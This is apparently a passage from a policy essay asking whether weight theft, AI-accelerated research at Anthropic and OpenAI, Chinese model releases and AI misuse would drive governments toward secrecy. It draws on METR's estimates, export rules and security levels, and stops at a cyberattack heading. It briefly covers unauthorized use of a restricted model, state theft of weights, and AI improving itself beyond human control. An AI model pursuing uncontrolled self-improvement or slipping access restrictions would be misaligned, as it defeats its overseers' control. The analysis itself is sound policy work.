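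Limiting a model to selected customers can fail quickly. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a few people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release in April. A source said they kept using it, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group could use the model but had not copied it. When the government restricted the next version of Mythos two months later, it gave a reason other than this incident.

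| Case | What outsiders got | Known government response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of the company's technology | None |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers | Prosecution and sanctions |
| Distillation, disclosed in 2026 | Answers for training rival models | Diplomatic complaints, a public advisory and some help with security |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | None |
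| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Staff and business data, taken in a test | None |

None of these cases led directly to export controls. The closest precedent for stolen weights is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had shared the model with selected researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Two senators wrote to Meta demanding an explanation. The government did not restrict the model, and that July Meta released the next version for anyone to download. LLaMA was much less capable than today's models, so officials had less to fear from that leak than they would from one today.

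### Why a theft might lead to secrecy

A theft of weights would have several features of what Birkland calls a focusing event. It would be sudden and have a culprit, and the public could grasp it without understanding how AI works. The best precedent is the Soviet spy ring whose exposure in 1946 led to a stricter Atomic Energy Act. A theft would also make the matter the responsibility of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, which are used to dealing with spies through clearances and secrecy.

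Protecting weights against a top state might itself require secrecy. Aschenbrenner expects it to take data centers cut off from outside networks, staff with security clearances, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and constant testing by the NSA or a similar body. His essay cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even if a company did everything it could on its own, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought getting the odds below ten percent would take something close to a government project. If the expert is right, a government that wanted Level 5 security would end up with a largely secret program, even if it did not want to hide AI research from the public.

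Much of this argument depends on whether the government would insist on Level 5. According to Aschenbrenner, the computers that answer customers' questions would need the same protection as those that train models, which would make it very hard to sell a model to millions of people. A government that wanted to keep the industry's revenue might settle for Level 4 and accept some risk of theft. State control also does not guarantee safety. Ladish describes how China stole plans for the F-35 fighter by hacking some of the less secure companies working on it.

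### Why it might not

The public may never hear about a theft. Ladish says that most attacks by states go undetected, since few of the targets named in leaked NSA records appeared in public reports. A company that does find a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did, and a government may stay silent to avoid showing the thief what it knows. This makes a public scandal less likely, but it reduces the chance of secrecy less, because officials could act on a theft that only they knew about. In 1960, officials agreed to make centrifuge research secret because of reports the public never saw.

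Secrecy cannot recover stolen model weights. This matters less for AI than for nuclear weapons, because developers replace their best models within months, while a bomb design can stay useful for decades. Secrecy imposed after a theft of weights would mostly protect the next model. The theft of a training method is harder to make up for, because the thief can keep improving on it.

Measures less drastic than secrecy have usually suited these cases better. Developers can close the false accounts that distillers use, a vendor can repair its systems, and a court can send a thief to prison. These measures also let officials show the public a response without disrupting research. The main exception would be a theft that such measures clearly could not have prevented.

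### What kind of theft would change policy

A theft would be most likely to change policy if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that the NSA already considered dangerous, and investigators found out while the model was still among the best. They would also need convincing evidence of who did it. The Ding case shows how hard that can be to prove in court, though officials could act on intelligence that no jury would see. If someone then used the stolen model in an attack, it would be much harder to argue that the theft didn't matter.

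The response would also depend on how the thief got the weights. If the company had protected them poorly, Congress would probably blame the company and demand security standards. If a trusted employee had walked out with the weights of a well-protected company, officials would have a stronger case for requiring clearances.

The US government would probably turn to export controls first, because the existing regulations fit model weights better than remote access. The Commerce Department could, perhaps within days, send a company a letter barring its foreign staff from the weights. Mandatory security standards would take longer, since they would probably require a new law. Limits on publication would make little sense after a theft of weights, because they would not have prevented it.

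Such limits would be easier to justify if a spy had taken training methods, but that kind of theft is harder to prove because it may leave no trace on a company's network. If a Chinese model later used the same method, its developers could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had thought of it themselves.

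## Would proof that AI is speeding up AI research bring secrecy?

The training methods a spy might steal would be worth more if AI systems were helping to invent them. In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that automated research was speeding up their work, and an outside evaluator had estimated the size of the speedup at Anthropic.

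### Why faster research makes secrets more valuable

Suppose a rival would need four months to get where the leading developer is now. If both move at the same speed, the gap stays at four months, and stealing everything the leader knows would save the rival four months of work.

Now suppose that AI lets the leader work twice as fast. Each month, the leader makes two months of progress at the rival's pace, so after six months its lead has grown from four months to 4 + (2 − 1) × 6 = 10 months. The same theft would then save the rival ten months of work instead of four.

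| Leader's speed compared with the rival's | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.3 times | 5.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 times | 16 months | 28 months |

The calculation assumes that the rival's pace and the leader's speed-up both stay constant. It also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader's products, papers or former employees, and that it has the computing power to use whatever it steals. If the rival's pace rose to one and a half times what it was, the lead after six months would be seven months of work at the old pace, which the rival could then do in less than five months.

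A rival that stole the system doing the research might also start moving at the leader's speed, and would then gain more than ten months from the theft. But a leader that moves twice as fast also replaces its methods sooner, so an old leak matters less. Officials who accepted this reasoning would care most about the newest work, which few people outside the company have seen.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

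The most detailed public estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

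METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

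METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but said other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

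Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR added internal models, which their developer uses but has not released.

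Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If methods normally supply two-thirds of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double, since 2.5 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experimental compute matter equally, improving methods 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute takes about six times as much labor (2.5²). Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about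 twelve.

The same reasoning can also make impressive speed-ups look small. *My picture of the present in AI* says that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one part of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but he noted that colleagues disagreed.

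METR's result therefore supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, though its size is uncertain. METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so the result does not show that the company is advancing faster than its competitors. OpenAI may have sped up just as much, so the figure of two cannot be used directly in the calculation above. The assessment also provides little evidence about open-ended work, where answers are harder to score.

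### Research tasks and research judgment

OpenAI reported in November how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help an estimated 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

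These rates do not measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going. They come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and that choice changes as researchers learn what agents can do. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used another AI system to judge success. It found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but it could also mean that the company gives them a generous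 budget.

Planning matters because a research team with plenty of coding help may still waste its compute on the wrong experiments. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a related kind of judgment. Models are given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers may be wrong about which projects are worthwhile, so the test measures agreement with them more than quality.

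### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read made this claim less firmly, putting the central estimate just below two and saying the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)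 agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. It first said in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic defined the threshold itself. Still, the company had told the public in August that it was below a factor of two, so the later admission carries some weight. The filings also suggest that companies selling shares can hide only so much, because securities law requires them to tell investors about important risks.

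### Better methods or more computing power

A government trying to protect an American lead would have more reason to hide research if most progress came from better algorithms than if it came from larger training runs, which it could limit abroad by controlling chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government dropped in 2025, would have controlled the weights of closed models only above that threshold, so it would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models.

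Kaplan's account makes algorithmic secrets look more important than the weights of any one model. But it leaves out how much of the progress in methods came from AI, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that stole the methods without enough chips to run experiments would gain less than the worked example suggests.

### Companies are already hiding the evidence

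Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence needed to measure this is inside the companies, so they decide how much of it the public sees, unless a law requires them to disclose more.

Under the terms of METR's assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could not describe the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

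That explanation is plausible. A rival that learned which methods had sped up a competitor would know where to direct its own compute. Even learning that an expected bottleneck had not appeared could save it months of caution. American physicists withheld their measurement of carbon in 1940 for a similar reason, and German scientists later rejected carbon even though it was usable. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell which ones a neutral judge would have allowed. METR has a reason to be tactful, since it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

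The November redactions fit a pattern of withholding evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, it credited the advance to human researchers but said it could not publish the best evidence for this because the details were sensitive.

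Companies have also released some previously private measurements. Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be an assistant. He was responding to the same kind of chart that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published in November. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations. But during METR's visit, it dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety.

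Companies seem willing to publish how fast their AI research is progressing while keeping their methods secret. This serves the public fairly well until someone disputes the reported speed, because checking it may require details of those methods.

None of this counts as a shift to secrecy, since no government required it. Withholding by companies could make such a shift less likely, because officials have less reason to classify what a company already guards. It could also make a later shift harder to notice. If the NSA asked Anthropic to redact a passage that the company would have redacted anyway, the published report would look the same.

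### What governments have said

American federal policy has paid more attention to hacking than to automated research. A model that greatly sped up AI research but fell below the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409 would not count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's proposed clearances concern code-breaking.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system's potential to improve itself in ways that escape human control. Neither this bill nor the pending SAFE AI Act would classify AI research, but the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they would see company secrets and have to keep them.

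Some states have already passed reporting laws. A reference guide listed in METR's *Notes* covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. California's law is the most relevant here because it applies to models that a company uses only internally. It requires companies to tell the government more than they tell the public. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

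British and Chinese institutions have mostly treated automated research as a safety question. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the UK's AI Security Institute helped to produce, said that progress could accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models in July 2025 for seven risks, including uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed even the early warning line for that risk. These documents predate the faster progress that METR measured, and they are weak evidence of what either country's intelligence agencies think.

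The companies themselves have asked for rules. OpenAI said in September that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. It wanted to balance this openness against protecting security and proprietary information. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also called for mandatory safety rules and hoped that companies would voluntarily slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month.

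### Secrecy or reporting rules

One reason to expect secrecy is the value of the lead. If officials became convinced that an American company was moving twice as fast as its Chinese rivals, they would think each leaked method helped those rivals more than before. They would not need a public disaster to act. The 1960 report on centrifuges and the companies' 2026 warnings about encryption both prompted action in private, and evidence about automated research could reach officials the same way.

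The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, however, because automated AI research covers most of what a frontier company does. A method for breaking a cipher is a specific danger, so officials can name the research they want stopped. Stopping or classifying automated AI research would slow the companies the government wants to keep ahead of China. Officials could instead protect the most valuable methods with clearances and better security, while leaving products on sale.

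Doubt about the evidence also favors a milder response. METR's estimates range from slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on the analysis, and the key data are unavailable to most critics. Measurement may also get harder, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming more difficult to measure as they improve. Officials who do not want to act can always ask for a better study, while those who do may choose reporting rules because demanding the missing data is easier than restricting a whole field. Mowshowitz, for example, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

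The public response so far fits this second expectation better. The general press reported METR's finding the same day, under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). A month later, the debate was mainly about slowing down and disclosing more. But a month is short compared with the roughly eight months that the centrifuge restrictions took, and a similar delay after METR's report would run to July 2027. Officials could also be acting privately, as they did on encryption for months before the public heard.

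Gradual evidence could also suddenly become hard to ignore. Cotra argues that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though this could easily be wrong because compute for experiments may run short. An AI system that made a major training advance without human help would still be far easier for a minister or senator to understand than a change in an index. A growing gap between the best internal American models and the best Chinese ones would also be far easier to understand, if intelligence agencies could measure it.

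Reporting rules are the more likely response to evidence like METR's, and they may bring some secrecy. A regulator that collects data on algorithmic progress has to protect the data from rivals, and it will probably promise companies confidentiality to get honest answers. A slowdown agreement would create pressure for more openness. Companies that promised to stop at a common limit would want proof that their competitors had stopped too, and a government would want the same proof from a foreign rival. Neither could get it without revealing something about its own research.

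## Would a leap by a rival state bring secrecy?

A country can guard its research well and still lose its lead because a rival makes a sudden advance. Officials could then hide their country's models and methods so that the rival learns nothing more from them, or spread them faster to win users and allies before the rival does. The United States faced such a surprise in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it responded with limits on chips and a push to export American AI. China encourages its companies to release models openly, but it is also building a system that could stop such releases.

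### When to hide and when to spread

Secrecy helps a country only if it has something its rival lacks. A country that is still ahead after its rival's leap usually does, because the rival may need a method it has not yet found to take the next step. A country that has fallen behind has less worth stealing and more to gain from learning how its rival made the leap.

If the rival's best model is open-weight, developers elsewhere can download and study it, which makes catching up easier. But customers can download it too, so a government that withholds its own country's models sends those customers to the rival.

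| | The rival's best model is closed | The rival's best model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| The country is still ahead | Hiding methods can protect the lead, and selling access keeps users | Hiding the best methods still helps, but users will leave unless they can get something cheap or open |
| The country has fallen behind | Catching up matters most; secrecy might conceal a weakness | Developers can study the rival's model, and secrecy achieves little |

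A government can combine the two responses by protecting companies' training methods while letting them sell a model widely. It therefore helps to distinguish between measures that restrict the models themselves, the knowledge of how to build them, and inputs such as chips. Limits on chips make it harder for a rival to train a model but leave everyone free to study and publish, so they are not a shift to secrecy.

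### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced one, o1, four months earlier, but hid its full reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a license that allows almost any use, along with a paper on how it trained the model. The central idea is that the model attempts the same mathematics or programming problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better-than-average ones.

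R1 roughly matched o1. In DeepSeek's tests, it solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1, and did somewhat worse on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It had used Nvidia's H800 chips, which were designed to meet American export limits and did so until Washington tightened them in 2023.

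On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also thought cheaper methods could be good for it. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik. As with Sputnik, the government's response involved little secrecy.

| 2025 | US measure | What it did |
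|---|---|---|
| From January | The Navy, NASA, Texas and others banned DeepSeek from official devices | Restricted officials' use of the rival's model |
| April | The Commerce Department required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Restricted inputs |
| May | The department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies about Huawei's chips | Eased limits for friendly countries, discouraged use of a rival's inputs |
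| July | Nvidia said the government would allow H20 sales again | Eased the April limit |
| July | The AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models, and an order promoted exports of American AI | Spread models |

None of these measures hid an American model or method. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced nine days after R1's release came closest to limiting knowledge. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China and stopped American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Congress had not passed it by the end of July.

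R1 did not cause everything in the table. Trump had ordered work on the action plan on 23 January, before the market reacted, and the United States had been limiting chip sales to China since 2022. The device bans were clearly a response to DeepSeek. The April license probably was too, in part, since Chinese orders for the H20 had jumped after R1, but the government dropped that limit within three months.

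Secrecy would have achieved little against R1, because DeepSeek had already published a method that worked, and American companies were still slightly ahead and already kept their own methods private. The American government responded as one would expect of a country that leads a rival whose models are open. But an administration that wanted to sell American technology would probably have done much the same without R1. The episode is also weak evidence of how officials would react to a Chinese model that was closed and clearly better than any American one.

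### Chinese progress in 2026

Nothing from China in 2026 had the same effect on markets, but the gap narrowed. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, were rapidly catching up with the frontier. In October, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, still put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead and attributed this partly to American chip controls.

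American officials reacted to the 2026 Chinese models mainly by accusing their developers of distillation. Officials who think a rival is copying American models have a reason to restrict access to them, while those who think it is inventing its own methods have little to gain from hiding American ones.

In November the United States returned to restricting inputs. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centers to get a license to use such chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,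 with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The rule attaches the license to the physical chips and what the data center does with them, so it avoids a difficulty the Commerce Department faced in June, when it had to treat access to a running model as an export. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The bureau also repeated that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology.

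Chip limits can reduce the need for secrecy, because a rival without enough computing power cannot make full use of what it learns. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost overseas chips entirely. But a chip shortage also makes training methods that need fewer chips more valuable. If the November rule works, American officials may shift some of their concern from stolen weights to stolen methods.

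### Beijing's support for open models

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China must encourage open source and sharing. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that Xi promised to promote Chinese open-source models abroad and to train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi also called in the speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese law already requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis, but Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

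China has commercial and political reasons to support openness. Its models attract foreign developers who want something cheap and adaptable, and those developers then have a reason to keep using Chinese technology. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own machines. These reasons would weaken if Chinese companies had plenty of chips and a model good enough to sell at a high price.

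### Limits on people and company sales

China has gone further than the United States in restricting AI researchers' travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. In September, officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. That month, China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

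These travel limits restrict the spread of knowledge more directly than any American chip rule. A researcher may never have written down which experiments failed or how to keep a long training run stable. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a Singapore-based analyst, on the barriers to movement between the two countries: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." But a travel limit does not stop researchers from publishing, and DeepSeek can release a model whose creators are not allowed to leave the country.

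InternetUA traces part of the concern to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal and took steps to limit American investment in sensitive companies. Buying a company can transfer its code, its staff and their experience at once, so foreigners could easily avoid controls on exported files if they were allowed to buy the exporter. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that in July officials were considering closer oversight of foreign takeovers and a ban on foreign manufacturers producing advanced chips from Chinese designs.

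### The October 2026 draft

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

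The 16 October proposal was milder than the strictest of these. China's commerce and science ministries would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment but required exporters to register at once. Registration covers sales and licenses of listed technology. It also covers cases in which the technology's owner comes under foreign control, as would happen in a deal like the one for Manus.

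The proposed bans cover AI that writes and alters malicious code, as well as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents built for defense or critical infrastructure. A second group could be exported from China with a license. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that this group includes models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both meet the size threshold.

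China's restrictions on technology exports have generous exceptions. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the commerce ministry as saying that the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners may therefore keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but installing the model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export. Technology that is already public is exempt, and a company that wants to release restricted technology openly gets an automatic license, usually as soon as it files the paperwork. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of an AI cooperation organization, similar to the AI packages that the United States offers its friends and allies.

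Chinese companies kept releasing models under the temporary registration rule. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within a week of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

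So far the draft is a smaller step towards secrecy than the travel limits. It is also more transparent than the American framework, since China published its numerical threshold for comment while the American threshold is classified. But it gives officials a way to close the field quickly, because a ministry that issues automatic licenses can stop issuing them, and by then it will have a register of who is sending what to whom. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, even though it isn't doing so now.

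### What could turn China to secrecy

A Chinese lead in AI is the leap that would most plausibly bring secrecy. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* interpreted China's July 2025 restrictions on battery technology exports as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) connect the new draft to China's shift from only importing technology to exporting it as well. The October list also includes solar power, where China has long been ahead. If the pattern holds for AI, the United States could face a leap unlike R1, in which the better model is Chinese and nobody outside China can download it.

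China might also act because a model is dangerous, even if it is not the best in the world. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing by showing how AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies were trying to build their own versions. Anyone could use an open-weight Chinese model with that ability, including people attacking Chinese hospitals. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology and the limits on AI tools that find software flaws suggest that officials have considered this risk.

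Another foreign purchase like that of Manus, or the departure of a well-known research team, would probably bring more limits on people. The effect of losing access to chips is harder to predict. The loss could make Beijing guard its best methods, but it would also leave Chinese companies less able to serve foreign customers from their own data centers, giving them a reason to keep releasing model weights.

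American secrecy could push China toward either secrecy or openness. If American researchers stopped publishing, Chinese officials might think their own companies' papers were helping a rival that shared nothing in return. They would also know less about American progress and might prepare for the worst. But each American model that foreigners cannot use leaves room for a Chinese one. Xi made his appeal for openness less than three weeks after Washington lifted its ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Other countries had just seen how suddenly they could lose access to an American model.

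### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

Two governments can tighten controls at about the same time because one is responding to the other, or because both are responding to the same dangerous technology. The timing and target of the controls, and what happens when one side relaxes them, can help distinguish between these explanations.

In August 2020 China restricted exports of several AI technologies, including the kind that recommends content to users, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The timing and target suggest that China was reacting to American pressure on TikTok, which depends on that technology. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a ban on transactions with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which was under pressure to sell the app's American business. The export restrictions gave Beijing a say in any sale.

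The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Gradient Flow dates the Chinese talks on model exports to June, the month of the American ban, and an analyst quoted by PBS News thought the October draft could be a response to Western countries' demands for control over their own technology. But the travel limits began before Anthropic announced Mythos or the United States restricted any model. The talks in China also continued after the American ban ended, and the resulting draft applies to every country and includes gene therapy. China's restrictions look more like an effort to protect technology it values than retaliation for a particular American order.

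American capabilities probably influenced Beijing more than American secrecy did. Mythos's capabilities frightened Chinese officials, and would have done so even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. The two influences are hard to separate because the most capable models are also the ones that companies and governments restrict.

China's commerce ministry denies that its revised technology export controls target any country, but says that other major economies have export controls too and that it followed international practice (ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). One government's controls can thus make another's easier to justify, even without causing them. Chinese officials would have reason to cite foreign examples whatever their motives, so the statement is only slight evidence that China was reacting to other countries' controls.

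There is even less sign that Chinese actions influenced American policy. The American directive in June followed a report from Amazon about Fable 5's safeguards. The November rule came a month after the Chinese draft, but Morrison Foerster links it to concern about chips being diverted to China. A Fudan University commentary on American export policy describes even Washington's effort to spread its AI as a move toward a worldwide licensing system run by the White House. If Chinese officials share that view, American openness will not reassure them much.

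A clearer test would be a case in which only one side's policy changed. Suppose the United States classified some AI research and within weeks China stopped granting automatic licenses, though no Chinese model had become more capable. That would be good evidence that secrecy spreads between rivals, especially if China resumed the licenses once the United States reversed its decision. If China closed its models just after taking the lead, without any change in American policy, its lead would be the better explanation. The dialogue on advanced AI that the two governments set up in September, which includes a channel for reporting incidents, gives each a way to explain a new restriction before the other assumes the worst.

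## Would a disaster caused by misuse of AI bring secrecy?

The trigger here is actual harm, meaning that someone uses an AI system to kill or injure people, steal from them, or damage things they rely on. A test showing that a model could do these things does not count. Misuse hurts people directly, whereas a rival's progress worries governments because of what it might lead to. The US directive of June 2026 followed fears of misuse, but when hackers using AI broke into many organizations that autumn, the government mostly issued warnings.

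What a government might want to hide depends on the kind of harm. Software owners can fix the flaw behind a cyberattack, but they have to know about it first. A biological attack is harder to counter, because vaccines take months or years to develop. People protect themselves from fraud and false rumors mainly by learning how the tricks work. If a government's own forces cause the harm, the government may want to hide its mistakes.

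### Cyberattacks

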